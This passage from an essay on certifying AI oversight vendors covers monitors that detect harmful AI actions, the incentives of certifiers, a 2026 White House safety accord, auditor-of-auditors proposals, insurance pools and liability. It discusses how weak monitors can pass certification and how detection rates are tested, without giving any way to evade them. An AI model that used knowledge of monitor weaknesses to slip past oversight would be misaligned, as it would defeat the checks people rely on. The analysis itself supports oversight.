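The seal could have attracted worse sites without making any site worse. A dishonest site has more to gain from looking trustworthy than a famous one does, so if the requirements are easy, dishonest sites will be more likely to apply. The same could happen among oversight vendors. Suppose 20 of 100 vendors sell a weak monitor, and 60% of them apply for a certificate, as do 20% of the 80 good vendors. If every applicant passes, 12 of the 28 certified monitors are weak, or 43%, more than double the share in the whole market. If the certifier runs a detection test that fails nine in ten of the weak monitors and none of the good ones, the share drops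 to about 7%.

Edelman's figures come from consumer websites of the mid-2000s, and a bank buying a monitor should read a report more carefully than a shopper looks at a logo. About 95% of the sites with the TRUSTe seal were fine, and TRUSTe certified privacy practices and never promised that a site was safe in every respect. Still, somebody should repeat the comparison for AI certificates once there are enough of them, by running the same unseen cases on certified and uncertified monitors.

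### The White House accord

The dispute over who may assess AI companies became much more urgent on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside assessor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports.

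Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes the accord's third layer, under which each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

The clause doesn't define "as intended", and presumably the company decides what it intended. A monitor that misses most harmful actions could still pass, as it could with a SOC 2 report.

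The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), it names no auditors. The voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration had the same gap. Fortune (2023) noted that they called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology.

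*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that one signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

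In December the companies agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could therefore start a month before the company has the standards that the auditor will check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

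The accord covers the makers of frontier models, so it places no obligations on oversight vendors. But if one of those makers used an outside service to monitor its models, the accord's auditor would presumably have to examine that service. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards for AI safety, and the kind of assessor they accept as independent could easily become the norm for smaller companies.

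### An assessor asks for rules on assessors

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality, and a customer or regulator would struggle to tell them apart.

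In one of Desai's examples, a firm helps a developer design its safety controls and later evaluates them. In another, an assessor finds a serious security flaw and the developer pushes to narrow the scope of the assessment. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, independent review of assessors' work, and reports that state what they left out.

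Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would gain from rules that its cheaper competitors can't meet. Another auditor with a similar interest argues in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that a credible market protects the public and also keeps careful auditors from "being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly.

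That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the gap in the accord is plain from its text. But the interest may help explain what the proposal leaves unchanged. Desai would have assessors disclose and manage their conflicts, while the company being assessed would still choose and pay them. The Gujarat trial suggests that how assessors are chosen and paid is the part most worth changing.

### A public body that inspects auditors

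Brundage and colleagues go further and propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The AI equivalent would be a nonprofit that sets standards, accredits auditors, fines them for serious violations and withdraws credentials. Government would have the final say on its standards, but the nonprofit could pay more than government salaries, which would help it hire people who can earn a lot in industry.

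One way to check a certifier would be to give a second auditor the same access and have it repeat the audit. Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If one certifier measured 95% for an oversight service's monitor and another measured 81% for the same version, customers would learn how much the number depends on who wrote the test cases.

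Public bodies can lose their independence too. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, an independent division of the US Commerce Department that works on AI standards, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. To protect a new body from such influence, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint its board, that many board members come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and that its funding be varied. The new body would still need legislation, which could take years. In the meantime, they want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for public reports on audit quality.

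### What the UK chose

The UK government compared three ways to improve the firms that assess AI. It left the certification of AI products themselves out of its plan.

| Option | What somebody would check | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and conduct | Customers could see that a firm employs qualified people | Few suitable courses exist, and the profession's boundaries are unclear |
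| Process certification | One method, such as a bias audit or a performance test | Different firms' services would become more consistent | Methods are still changing, and many assessments are made to measure |
| Accreditation | The assessing firm's competence and impartiality | A recognised mark that also counts abroad | Too few standards exist to accredit firms against |

The government chose to start with professional certification because it thinks the market isn't mature enough for the other two. It planned to bring together professional and standards bodies, whose first tasks would include writing a voluntary code of ethics and describing the skills assessors need. A certification or registration scheme would follow, possibly beginning with auditors.

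Setting professional standards for AI assurers is a sensible response to a shortage of skill. Certificates of competence in AI assurance already exist, but the UK government found their quality hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them. A buyer of a detection test would benefit from knowing that the tester understands confidence intervals. But a code of ethics does little to stop auditors from favouring clients they fear losing. Gujarat's environmental auditors already had the regulator's approval when they reported that 7% of industrial plants exceeded the particulate limit. The true figure was 59%.

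Process certification would suit detection tests better than it would suit most AI assurance work, because much of the method is the same for every monitor. For example, every test should use unseen cases, fix the pass mark in advance and report an interval. A standard could set those rules and leave the certifier to choose the cases, which have to change each time.

### Who else could pay?

An insurer that covers losses from missed harmful actions has a reason to want an accurate assessment, because an inflated detection rate leads it to charge too little. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. A customer list leaking because a monitor failed to catch it is an everyday risk. But some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI, while others sell special policies for it, and customers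 may not know whether they are covered.

An insurer's interest also stops at its policy limit. If it pays at most $1 million per incident, it has little reason to investigate whether a monitor would miss an attack that costs $50 million. It may also keep its findings private, because they help it set prices.

A pool would avoid both problems. Each vendor would pay in a share of its revenue, and the pool's operator would draw a certifier by lot, pay it a set fee, and send a second certifier to a few vendors each year. A certifier would no longer have to fear losing the client, so the $7.5 million penalty in the earlier example could be far smaller and still work. Its main fear would be losing its place in the pool. But if the fee is set too low, certifiers will save money by writing fewer cases.

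### Should certifiers pay for false certificates?

Punishing a certifier has some precedent. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised to make on certified websites. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 per missed check, which is probably no more than the checks would have cost.

Customers who lose money could also have a right to sue the certifier. That right would be easiest to use if the certificate made a precise statement. A court can check from records whether a monitor blocked 380 of 400 test attempts, but it would find it much harder to decide whether the monitor offers "effective protection". A customer couldn't win merely because the monitor missed an attack, since a 95% detection rate means some attacks get through.

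Brundage and colleagues warn that too much liability could be counterproductive. Auditors usually have far less money than AI companies or insurers. If a certifier earns $300,000 from an assessment and could face a claim for $50 million, it may turn down the risky services that most need assessment. A company unhappy with an honest report might also sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They want it to be narrow, so that the developer or the auditor is still responsible for any harm.

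For oversight services, it would be reasonable to cap a certifier's liability for carelessness at some multiple of its fee, but not its liability for knowingly issuing a false certificate. The cap would keep small certifiers in business, while those that lied would still face ruinous losses.

### The case against stricter rules

All of these remedies take time and money, and vendors would pass most of the cost on to customers. The UK government points to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many companies dropped out because of the price. If approving a detection test took that long, the test would miss any new kinds of attack that appeared in the meantime.

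Qualified people are also scarce. The UK government estimates that AI assurance employs 12,500 people in Britain, but firms still struggle to find staff who understand all of machine learning, law and auditing, and mostly train auditors themselves. Allowing only accredited certifiers to test monitors could therefore make vendors wait. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, and letting people without accreditation do technical work under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the result. This would suit detection tests, because the people best at devising new attacks, such as ways to steal a customer list, may never have worked for an audit firm.

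Small vendors have the most to lose. Desai also warns that the market will have gaps if assurance costs too much for small developers, and wants requirements to match the risk. A pool can reduce this problem, but only by having large vendors pay for small ones. With a levy of 1% of revenue, the vendor that sells 10 million checks a day at one cent each would pay $365,000 a year, and a startup that sells 100,000 a day would pay $3,650. If each assessment cost $300,000, covering one startup would take the surplus from about five large vendors, which would be paying to certify a competitor.
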